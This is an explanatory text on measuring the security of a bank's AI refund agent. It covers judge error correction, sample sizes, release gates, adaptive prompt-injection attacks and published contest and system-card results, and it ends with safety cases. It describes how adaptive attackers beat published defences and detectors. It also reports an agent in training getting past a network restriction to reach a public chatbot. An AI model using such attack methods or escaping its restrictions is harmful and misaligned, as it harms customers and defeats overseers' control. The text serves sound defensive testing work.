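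The bank's requirement concerns generalized accuracy, because fraudsters will send messages that aren't among the validator's 300. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes the publication, shows that generalized accuracy needs wider intervals than benchmark accuracy does. Two models may therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even though the evidence doesn't show that they differ on similar questions in general.

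Keller and colleagues also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. Suppose the validator sends 300 different messages ten times each, and 30 of the 3,000 attempts succeed. If three messages succeeded every time, the developers can study those three. If 30 messages succeeded once each, the agent is inconsistent, and fixing individual phrasings won't help much. NIST describes two reasoning tasks on which models averaged about 83%. Their results varied more from question to question on word problems about simple tables, while on logical fallacies they answered the same question less consistently.

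To estimate both kinds of variation, Keller and colleagues use generalized linear mixed models, which estimate an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each question. In tests on 22 AI models and three benchmarks, this method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions. It is probably better suited to capability benchmarks, where right and wrong answers are both common, than to the bank's test, where no successes, or only three, provide little data for estimating the difficulty of 300 attacks.

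### When the judge makes mistakes

For refunds, the bank's records show whether an attack worked. The requirement about fraudulent account numbers is harder to check. A program could search each reply for the number that the testers planted, but it would also flag a reply that warned the customer not to pay into that account. In such cases, testers often use an LLM judge, a language model instructed to decide whether an attack succeeded.

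Wan and colleagues gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers, which came from two older Llama models under GCG attacks. One of the researchers had labelled the answers by hand and counted 48 successes: a rate of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight agreed on 928 answers, almost all of them failures, but 39 of the 48 labelled successes were among the 112 answers that divided the judges. Four of the judges made these errors, measured against the human labels:

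| Judge | What it checks | Successes missed, out of 48 | False alarms, out of 992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | Whether the answer lacks a refusal phrase | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Whether the text is unsafe | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | Whether the answer clearly does what the request asked | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Whether the answer, read without the request, is harmful | 35 | 45 |

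Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm, while others are errors, as when OpenAI Moderation flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% when a score of 3 or higher counted but 1.3% when only a 5 did. One person provided the labels, so another labeller might have classified some borderline cases differently.

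If the validator knows how often a judge errs, she can correct its count. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of real failures that it leaves unflagged. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

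Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of replies as successful attacks. The success rate corrected for the judge's errors is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 10,000 replies, the judge would flag 200. About 101 of these would be real successes, out of 112 in total, and the other 99 would be false alarms among the 9,888 failed attacks.

Specificity matters most when successes are rare. If it were 98% instead of 99%, false alarms could account for the entire 2%, and the corrected rate would be zero. Llama Guard 3 had a specificity of about 98% in Wan and colleagues' test. With the same error rates, a system with a true success rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 2.9%.

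The validator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from replies that people have labelled, which adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · s(1 − s)/m₀ + θ² · r(1 − r)/m₁] / (r + s − 1)²

Here p is the observed rate in n replies, θ the corrected rate, r the judge's sensitivity and s its specificity. People have labelled m₀ failures and m₁ successes. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 test replies. On a labelled set, it found 45 of 50 successes and wrongly flagged 5 of 500 failures. An interval that ignored the judge's errors would run from 1.2% to 3.1%. Lee and colleagues' 95% interval, which includes a small-sample adjustment, runs from 0% to 2.6%. About half of the uncertainty comes from the labelled failures, so sending more test messages could remove only part of it.

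Fewer labels make the correction less dependable. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites research in which a related correction performed poorly with very few labelled examples. The paper also presents a free software package for such calculations.

A judge's error rates can also change from one test to the next. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five attacks. The four judges they tested were on average only slightly more accurate than chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack, the model and the topic.

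The near-chance result applies to difficult cases. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the data left out the plain refusals that make up most of a normal test and are easy to recognise. (The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless answers but attaches the percentages the wrong way round, 78% to harmful and 22% to harmless.)

The variation between attacks and models also causes problems for the correction formula. Lee and colleagues report that their estimate stays unbiased when the test replies differ in distribution from the labelled ones, but the formula still requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both. A validator who measured the judge on version 6 should therefore label a fresh sample from version 7. The International Network likewise recommends checking automated scores against human judgements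 on a representative sample.

Correction is not enough for the account-number requirement, because the limit is 0.1% and a judge with 99% specificity would flag 1% of replies even if the agent never failed. The validator should have a person read every flagged reply to remove the false alarms. People should also read a random sample of unflagged replies to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

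Testers can rely less on judges by first counting the violations that software can confirm, as *ScopeBench* (2026) does when testing whether agents stay within the limits of an assignment. If m is the share of runs with a violation that software can confirm, and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flags, the estimated violation rate is m + (1 − m)q. With 1% confirmed and 2% of the rest flagged, the estimate is just under 3%. Correcting q for the judge's errors, at the sensitivity and specificity used above, lowers the estimate to 2.1%. *ScopeBench* reports the confirmed rate and the uncorrected estimate as its main results and uses the corrected estimate to show how much the judge's errors might matter.

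### Telling two versions apart

Finding out whether version 7 is safer than version 6 usually takes a larger test than checking one version against a limit. Suppose the true rate of successful attacks is 2% for version 6 and 1% for version 7. In 300 attempts on each, the validator should expect six successful attacks on version 6 and three on version 7. But in about one such test in five, version 7 would do no better than version 6 by chance.

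The usual plan is to use a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and detects the real difference 80% of the time. That 80% is the test's power. For rates p₁ and p₂, the number of attempts for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The required sample size, n, is about 2,300 to distinguish a 2% failure rate from 1%, and about 4,700 to distinguish 1% from 0.5%. Kaur calculates that a test using AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would detect an improvement from 1% to 0.5% only 23% of the time. If a developer reports such an improvement from one run of AdvBench, it may be due to chance.

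Sending the same attacks to both versions can make a test more sensitive. Suppose the validator sends 1,000 messages to each. Five succeed against both versions, 15 only against version 6 and five only against version 7, so the totals are 20 and 10. A test that treats these as two unrelated samples gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. McNemar's test uses only the 20 messages whose results differed between versions, and calculates how often chance would split them at least as unevenly as 15 to five. This gives a p-value of 0.04. The 1,000 messages still need to be different from one another, because pairing doesn't correct for similar attacks.

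A judge's errors can create differences between systems' measured success rates that larger samples won't remove. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have a true success rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports a success rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. This can happen if it detects 76% of the first system's successes and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes, while the corresponding rates for the second system are 90% and 30%. A judge's error rates could shift in this way when a new version of an agent writes longer or more apologetic replies.

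Wan and colleagues found such differences in real data. Their human labels showed little difference between Llama-2 and Llama-3 under GCG attacks. The HarmBench classifier gave rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, partly because it missed 14 of Llama-3's answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation gave rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, largely because it flagged Llama-3's refusals. Only the OpenAI Moderation difference remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. It was more than five times the difference in the human labels. Wan and colleagues suggest repeating a comparison with more than one judge.

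### What a release gate lets through

A release gate turns the count into a pass or a fail. Suppose the bank passes any version with no successful attacks in 200 independent attempts. That result only supports an upper bound of 1.5%, so it does not show that the version meets the 1% requirement. The rule also rejects many agents that do meet it. An agent with a true rate of 0.5% passes with probability 0.995^200, or 37%, so the gate rejects it 63% of the time. An agent with a true rate of 2% passes 1.8% of the time.

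The validator can calculate the chance of passing for any rule before the test:

| Rule for passing | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 1% | True rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No success in 200 attempts | 82% | 37% | 13% | 1.8% |
| No success in 300 attempts | 74% | 22% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| At most 4 successes in 1,000 | over 99% | 44% | 2.9% | under 0.1% |
| At most 20 successes in 3,000 | over 99% | 92% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |

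Requiring 300 attempts without a successful attack, instead of 200, protects the bank better against weak agents but rejects even more of the good ones. Only a longer test that permits some successful attacks reduces both errors. With 3,000 attempts, an agent with a 0.5% attack success rate passes 92% of the time, while one with a 1% rate passes only 3.5% of the time. If the bank can't run 3,000 different attacks, the developers need to aim for a rate well below the limit, because an agent with a rate of 0.1% has a good chance of passing even the short tests.

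Repeated testing weakens any of these rules. Suppose the developers resubmit an agent with a true rate of 1% each time it fails the 200-attempt gate, without improving it. It has a 13% chance of passing each time, and a 51% chance of passing at least once in five tests. Developers who have seen the attacks that worked may also have blocked only those phrasings. The validator should therefore draw new attacks for each test, and her report should list every test of the agent, including the ones it failed.

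## Testing against attackers who adapt and try again

The validator chose her 300 hostile messages before the test and sent each one once, whatever the agent replied. A fraudster reads each refusal, changes his message and tries again. When a message gets him a refund, he sends it again from another account. Her result therefore holds for messages chosen the way she chose hers, but it doesn't predict how the agent will respond to messages an attacker chooses.

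### What retries do to a 1% failure rate

Call each thing an attacker might try to obtain, such as the refund of one kind of fee, a task. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. But the average success rate can also be 1% because every attempt works on 1% of tasks and no attempt works on the others. An attacker who picks one task at random and keeps trying it then has only a 1% chance of success, however many attempts he makes.

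| How the weakness is spread | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task fails 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| One task in ten fails 10% of the time, the rest never | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| One task in a hundred always fails, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A test with one message per task can't distinguish these three agents, though they need different repairs. A limit on retries would greatly help the first agent but not the third. The third agent is also the worst of the three once an attacker finds its blind spot, because every message aimed there gets a refund until the payment service's daily cap is reached. An attacker who sends the first agent a hundred messages gets about one refund.

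When tasks differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the success rate after k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all the tasks. This rate is never higher than it would be if every task had the average p. It can still underestimate a real attacker's success rate, because p rises as the attacker learns.

The validator should therefore send many attempts at each task and report how many tasks fell, as well as how many attempts succeeded. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the chance that k of them picked at random include at least one success is

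1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C again counts the ways to choose. Averaged over the tasks, this gives the success rate for any number of attempts up to n.

### Twelve defences that had passed their own tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some defences targeted prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its developer's rules. The researchers used automated attackers that propose a message, score the result and use the score to improve the next message, and also ran an online competition with over 500 participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

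The fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting, which marks untrusted text, and against a defence that repeats the user's request after that text. An automated search that adjusted its messages to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the search 96%.

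MELON is a defence that runs an agent twice and compares its actions to detect hidden instructions. The search beat it 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it. The search also beat three of four detectors, programs that flag hostile text, over 90% of the time, and the fourth 71% of the time. But it had access to each detector's confidence score, which a bank would not show its customers.

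On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%. The human figure combines all participants' results, so it doesn't show that one expert would beat the search.

Nasr and colleagues point out that these percentages don't rank the defences, because each defence was evaluated on roughly the test that its own designers had used. The percentages also don't show how much effort an attack takes, because the researchers deliberately allowed a lot of computing power to find out whether a defence could fail, rather than how quickly. They still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers.

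### Two public competitions

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest run by Gray Swan, a company that organises attacks on AI systems for their developers. Almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, for $171,800 in prizes. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%, and every model failed at least once in every scenario it faced. The organisers' average success rate, calculated per user session, is 12.7%. By the same measure, instructions hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct messages 5.7%, so the bank has reason to test payment references and attachments as hard as the chat window.

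The organisers then tried 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. One attack per scenario made models break their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attacks per scenario made most models break them in nearly all scenarios. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of attacks that have already worked.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, narrower Gray Swan contest in which 464 participants hid instructions in emails, files and web pages. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded.

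Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. The relative gap is smaller when results are counted by scenario, because at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A buyer who saw only the 0.5% figure would not guess that attackers had succeeded against Opus 4.5 in more than a third of the scenarios.

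Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against every model. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A test set collected from a weak model can therefore make a strong one look safer than it is. Attacks also did not always work again on the model they came from, though for the Claude and GPT models the rerun succeeded at least half the time.

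A few participants found many of the important attacks. One template, with small changes of wording, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues identified five such families of attack, and for each of four families, one participant wrote every example. Without those four people, the models might have looked considerably safer.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan has repeated the contest several times in 2026 and has added a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents in software that companies ship.

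### Injection figures in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Some cards give success rates by number of attempts, so readers can check how evenly a weakness is spread across tasks. The last column below shows the success rate that retries would produce if every task were equally weak.

| Model and test | One attempt | After several attempts | If every task were equally weak |
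|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5, newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the second from VentureBeat's report on the Opus 4.6 card, and the others from Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (2026). In every row, retries helped the attacker less than the formula for equally hard tasks predicts, so some tasks were much harder to break than others.

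Only the last three rows are comparable with one another, because they use the same 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. But Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models through public services that may have included some, so any resulting bias would favour the competitors.

Anthropic gave an automated attacker 200 attempts at each of 14 computer-use scenarios. With extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before acting, 0.54% of attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or about 15 of 2,800, all in one scenario. If each success had been equally likely to occur in any scenario, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. In the vulnerable scenario, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 55% of the time. An engineer who read only the average would probably look for a general weakness in the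 model and miss the one task that needs fixing.

The share of successful attempts and the number of broken scenarios can move in opposite directions. In a coding test of Claude Mythos 5, adding probes, which inspect incoming text for hidden instructions, lowered the share of successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11 out of 40. Both changes may be due to chance. The attacker in that test had learned its methods on earlier models, so a low success rate against a newer model doesn't show how that model would hold up against an attacker trained on it.

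Anthropic's earlier figures for browser use show why a breakdown by task matters. With improved safeguards in place, 1.4% of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded when the attacker had 100 attempts per environment. That rate alone doesn't show whether one environment was nearly defenceless or about three-quarters of them were eventually breached.

When Anthropic turned on its strongest safeguards, no browser attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 environments, with ten attempts in each. The safeguards seem to explain this result at least as much as the model does, although The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* credits the model. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 environments against Opus 5 with extended thinking and in 71 against Mythos 5. With them, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded either. If the 129 environments were a random sample, the same attacker could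 still succeed in up to 2.3% of similar environments, at 95% confidence.

Other developers disclose less, or report results in a form that can't be compared directly. VentureBeat contrasts Anthropic's 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in a browser with OpenAI's 0.963 for GPT-5.5. Anthropic's figure is the share of an adaptive attacker's attempts that succeeded, while OpenAI's is a score for robustness against known attacks, where higher is better. Subtracting 0.963 from 1 gives a failure rate of 3.7%, but this isn't comparable to the 31.5% because the two tests used different kinds of attack.

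None of these tests covers a dishonest user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says in its summary that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. For the bank, a good injection score therefore measures only resistance to attacks through attachments and payment references.

### Four ways to test

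| Method | What it finds | Main cost | Can the bank repeat it? | What a clean result means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Known weaknesses that have come back | Writing and replacing the messages | Yes, after every change | These attacks don't work now |
| Automated attacker | Variations on known methods, and tasks that fall after many tries | Computing time and an engineer to adapt it to each defence | Mostly, with the same program, settings and number of attempts | This program failed within its budget |
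| Expert red team | New methods, and weaknesses where the model, tools and permissions meet | Skilled people's time | Poorly, because the people learn and change | These people failed in the time they had |
| Public bounty | Ideas that nobody on the staff had | Prizes, judging and a safe copy of the system | Poorly, because the entrants change | Nobody who entered found or reported anything |

Gray Swan's two public contests paid only about $3 and $5 in prizes for each successful attack, but the organiser also has to cover staff, computing and the work of judging hundreds of thousands of attempts. A small bank's contest might not attract skilled attackers. The bank would also have to build a copy of the agent with invented customers, since it can't invite strangers to attack real accounts.

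An automated attacker suits a release requirement best, because the validator can hold the attacker's effort constant. The bank could require 95% confidence that an attacker given 50 attempts at each task would get an undeserved refund on fewer than 5% of tasks. Testing 59 different tasks would be enough if the attacker failed on all of them. A red team's findings don't fit such a requirement, because its experts choose the tasks they expect to break.

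### Dividing the budget and holding tests back

Suppose the bank has $100,000 a year for attack testing. It could spend $10,000 on the fixed set, $30,000 on an automated attacker, $45,000 on experts and $15,000 on joining a contest that someone else runs. This split is a judgement, since neither Nasr and colleagues nor the competition organisers compared budgets. Experts get the most because attacks written for other systems don't exploit the refund agent's own tools and rules. A shop that runs an unmodified chatbot with no tools could spend almost its whole budget on the two cheaper methods.

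The bank should run the fixed set first, then the automated attacker, and bring in the experts last, so that they don't spend expensive days on weaknesses the automated attacker would have found overnight. Every attack the experts find then goes into the fixed set or becomes a starting point for the automated attacker. If the experts find nothing new for two releases but the automated attacker keeps breaking tasks, the bank should move some of the money for experts to the automated attacker.

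Attackers in a test should know as much as possible about the defence, and Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers its details. Developers should not see all the attacks, because they may then block only those phrasings. Nasr and colleagues found that defences reporting near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

Test organisers already keep some attacks private. Gray Swan uses the collection from its first contest as a private leaderboard and has published only a small part of the second. Anthropic states that its models never see the 129 browser environments in training. But Gray Swan gives each participating developer the attacks that worked on that developer's own models. This helps the developer fix weaknesses, but those attacks can't later serve as an unseen test for the same developer. Fixed sets can also become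 too easy. Anthropic stopped reporting the older Gray Swan benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores barely distinguished one release from the next.

For the bank, the validator could give the developers half of the attacks and keep the rest sealed. She should divide them by method, because developers who get one wording of an attack have in effect seen any other wording of it in the sealed half. If a sealed attack reveals a serious hole, such as a way into customers' accounts, she has to tell the developers that day and write a replacement attack.

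### Do the rates mean anything outside the test?

*Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper, argued that attack success rates generally should not be compared across time or settings. Chouldechova and colleagues later made the narrower claim that the evidence often doesn't support the comparisons people make. Adaptive tests make comparison harder because the attackers change from one test to the next. A bigger prize or one gifted participant can raise the success rate even when the system hasn't changed.

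Test attackers also have advantages that real ones lack. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues report, participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker would have to discover both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Anthropic describes its threat model as deliberately permissive and adds that repeated attempts on a real service increase the chance of detection.

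"Upper bound" seems too strong, however, because the contest rates average over everybody's attempts, including beginners' mistakes and early drafts. Someone who already has a working attack succeeds far more often than 0.5% of the time, as the reruns show. The contest also gave the attacker only one turn, whereas the bank's customers can argue with the agent for an hour.

Adaptive testing may rank systems correctly even if it doesn't predict incidents. The contest gives this some support. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking, most models faced between 130 and 160 people, and the ranking of the models stayed largely the same throughout. The ranking also mostly held when every model faced the same set of attacks. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been clearly the weakest model in the contest but fell to fewer of the rerun attacks (45%) than Qwen3 VL (53%) or Amazon's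 Nova 1 Premier (51%). The bank could reasonably rely on a tenfold difference between two models and ignore a difference of a few percentage points.

A single successful attack can expose a weak defence. If a supplier claims that its filter stops prompt injection and a tester with an ordinary customer account gets past it, the claim is false, however many attempts the tester made and whether or not he resembles the average fraudster.

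To forecast losses, the bank needs to know how many attackers there will be and how long they will persist. Attack tests don't measure either, so the bank has to use its own records. A model with an 8.5% attack success rate costs the bank nothing if nobody attacks it, while one with a 0.5% rate can lose money every day if thousands of people do.

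## Deciding whether to release

With the tests of version 7 done, the bank has to decide whether it goes into service. The software engineer has proofs and tests of the limits in code, the validator has her measured rates, and the risk owner has an estimate of what the remaining failures would cost. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, treats a deterministic check, a statistical test and a person's judgement as different kinds of guarantee with no common scale. A good result on one requirement therefore can't make up for a failure on another, and the bank has to go through them one by one:

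| Requirement | Kind | Evidence for version 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund exceeds $200 or the fee charged | Absolute | Proof, plus tests at the boundary | Met |
| Refunds stay within $2,000 in 24 hours unless an employee approves more | Absolute | Proof of the counter, plus tests with simultaneous requests | Met |
| The agent opens no account but the customer's own | Absolute | Tests of the credential | Met |
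| At most 1% of hostile messages win an undeserved refund | Measured | No success in 300 attempts, upper bound 0.99% | Met |
| At most 0.1% of hostile texts put a fraudster's account number into a reply | Measured | No success in the first 1,000 attempts, upper bound 0.3% | Not shown |

If version 7 failed any of the first three, the bank would not release it, and nobody could sign off on an exception. The last row is harder to judge because the validator has finished only 1,000 of the 2,995 planned attempts. No attack has succeeded so far, so the product owner will want to call it a pass.

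Tan faced a similar choice in a trial on part of an aircraft wing. An AI model wrote the program that drew the part, and established software calculated the stresses in the part. The stresses looked favourable, but Tan had decided beforehand to require evidence that the answer stops changing as the software divides the part into finer pieces. Some results lacked sufficient evidence, so Tan did not pass them and referred them to an engineer to judge.

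At the bank, the risk owner can wait for the other 1,995 attempts, switch off the function that puts account numbers into replies, or grant a written exception. Suppose the agent reads 100 hostile texts a month and a customer who pays a fraudster loses $5,000. The expected loss is up to $1,500 a month at a rate of 0.3%, compared with $500 at the 0.1% limit. He could reasonably grant a 30-day exception while the validator finishes, provided the bank repays any customer who loses money.

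### What undeserved refunds can cost

At the 1% upper bound, 100 hostile messages a month lead to one undeserved refund, so the expected loss is $200 a month. This assumes that attackers' messages resemble the validator's.

Suppose a customer finds a message that always wins a $200 refund and posts it online, and the bank receives 1,000 copies the next day. All 1,000 succeed, and the bank loses $200,000 that day. An estimate based on a 1% success rate would be only ten refunds, which is too low because everyone is sending one of the few messages that work.

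With the daily cap, the payment service pays the first ten requests and holds the other 990 for an employee. If the bank notices within three days and switches off refunds, it loses $6,000.

| Situation | Loss without the cap | Loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month, 100 hostile messages, 1% succeed | $200 | $200 |
| 1,000 copies of a working message a day, stopped after one day | $200,000 | $2,000 |
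| The same, stopped after three days | $600,000 | $6,000 |
| The same, stopped after 30 days | $6 million | $60,000 |

The cap limits losses however many messages arrive and however attackers choose them, so it protects the bank in cases the measured rate can't account for. The bank still needs the measured rate because an agent that gave in to all 100 hostile messages in an ordinary month would lose $20,000 without reaching the cap on a typical day.

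The $6,000 figure also depends on how well employees review the held requests. If they approved one in ten of the 990, the bank would lose another $19,800 a day. Before the risk owner relies on the figure, someone should test the reviewers with realistic false requests.

### A harm that no cap covers

The bank can limit losses from undeserved refunds because they grow by at most $200 at a time. Detection within three days is far less useful against theft of account data, because switching off the agent doesn't get back records a fraudster has already copied.

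Suppose version 7 still had the old login that opens every account, and that a full leak would cost $20 million. To keep the expected loss at $200 a month, the chance of a leak would have to be at most 1 in 100,000 a month, or 1 in 10 million for each of the month's 100 hostile messages. By the rule of three, the validator would need about 30 million attempts without a failure to show that the rate per message was that low. She can't run that many, so the bank should refuse to release any version with that login, however well the model did in her tests, but it can release version 7 with the narrow credential.

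The credential does not stop the model from revealing personal details it learned in training. If the 20,000 conversations used to train version 7 contained names and account numbers, the model might repeat them without querying the database. The risk owner should ask whether the data engineer removed such details before training. If not, the bank should retrain the model, even though version 7 met every absolute requirement in the table.

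In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi makes a similar distinction about damage that OpenAI's models might do during training. He would accept some expected damage if the company could easily pay for it and did, but he regards unbounded damage as potentially a very different situation. A leak of account data is somewhere in between, because the bank might survive a $20 million bill, but paying it wouldn't make the customers' records private again.

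### Accepting the remaining risk

Residual risk is what remains once the controls are in place. For undeserved refunds, the risk owner could sign this statement:

> I accept that version 7 may refund fees that customers owed. I expect this to cost up to $200 in an ordinary month and up to $6,000 in one attack, which will come out of my budget. This acceptance lasts six months but ends at once if the bank finds four undeserved refunds in one month, if one attack costs more than $6,000, or if anyone changes the model, its instructions, its tools or the cap.

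The limit of four refunds comes from the measured rate. If 100 hostile messages arrive in a month and 1% succeed on average, four or more will succeed by chance in only about 2% of months. Four successes therefore suggest that the rate has risen or that there are more attackers, and either would undermine the estimate he signed. Under the six-month limit, he must review the decision even if nothing seems to have gone wrong, because attackers keep learning.

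A condition for ending a risk acceptance also needs a deadline for acting on it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes such a deadline at OpenAI. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, teams have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

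People don't always act that fast. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an incident on September 20, 2026, in which an agent in training got past a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitor alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop until about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule covered that run, the teams missed the deadline. The bank could avoid such a delay by having the payment service switch off refunds automatically when nobody answers an alert in time.

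### The assurance case

An assurance case explains why meeting those requirements makes the agent acceptable, which the table of results doesn't do. It sets out a structured argument from evidence to a claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the assurance case a safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a case for the bank's agent would not hold at another bank with no daily cap. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, so somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable.

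A short case for the refund agent could look like this:

The claim that no attack using undeserved refunds will cost the bank more than $6,000 depends on four others. The first is that the payment service pays at most $2,000 in 24 hours without an employee's approval. A proof of the counter and tests with simultaneous requests support this. The second is that the bank notices an attack and switches off refunds within three days, which is supported by two drills, one of them over a weekend. The third is that the agent has no other way to pay out money. The evidence for this is the architect's list of permissions, compared with the live credentials. The fourth is that employees refuse fraudulent requests above the cap, for which there is no evidence yet.

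Writing the argument down has exposed a gap in line 4. The bank can now test the reviewers or make a weaker claim.

Cases often go wrong because the evidence supports something narrower than the claim. The proof in line 1, for example, covers only the counter and would not support the claim without line 3. A team may also copy the case for version 6 and change only the version number. Or it may count the same evidence twice, since two LLM judges that agree may be making the same mistake. Tan cites research that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models.

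Authors also tend to collect evidence for the answer they want. One remedy is a pre-mortem, in which reviewers imagine that the release has failed and work out why. This may also help with what thezvi calls the enumeration pattern, which worries him in OpenAI's plans for safety cases. A team can list and address every risk it has thought of and still miss others.

Those plans apply to an earlier decision, whether to continue training a model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards the attempts that score well. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational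 north star". The company concedes that it will be hard to make these cases as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of incidents in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds for blocking a run, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

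Under the proposal described in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. The reviewers would include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. A run would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time.

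The vetoes resemble the bank's rule that the security engineer, the validator and the risk owner can each refuse a release. But all three of OpenAI's reviewers work for the company that wants the run to continue. thezvi would ideally add the board and members of the technical staff. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer that follows all of them must still decide separately whether to release the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release.

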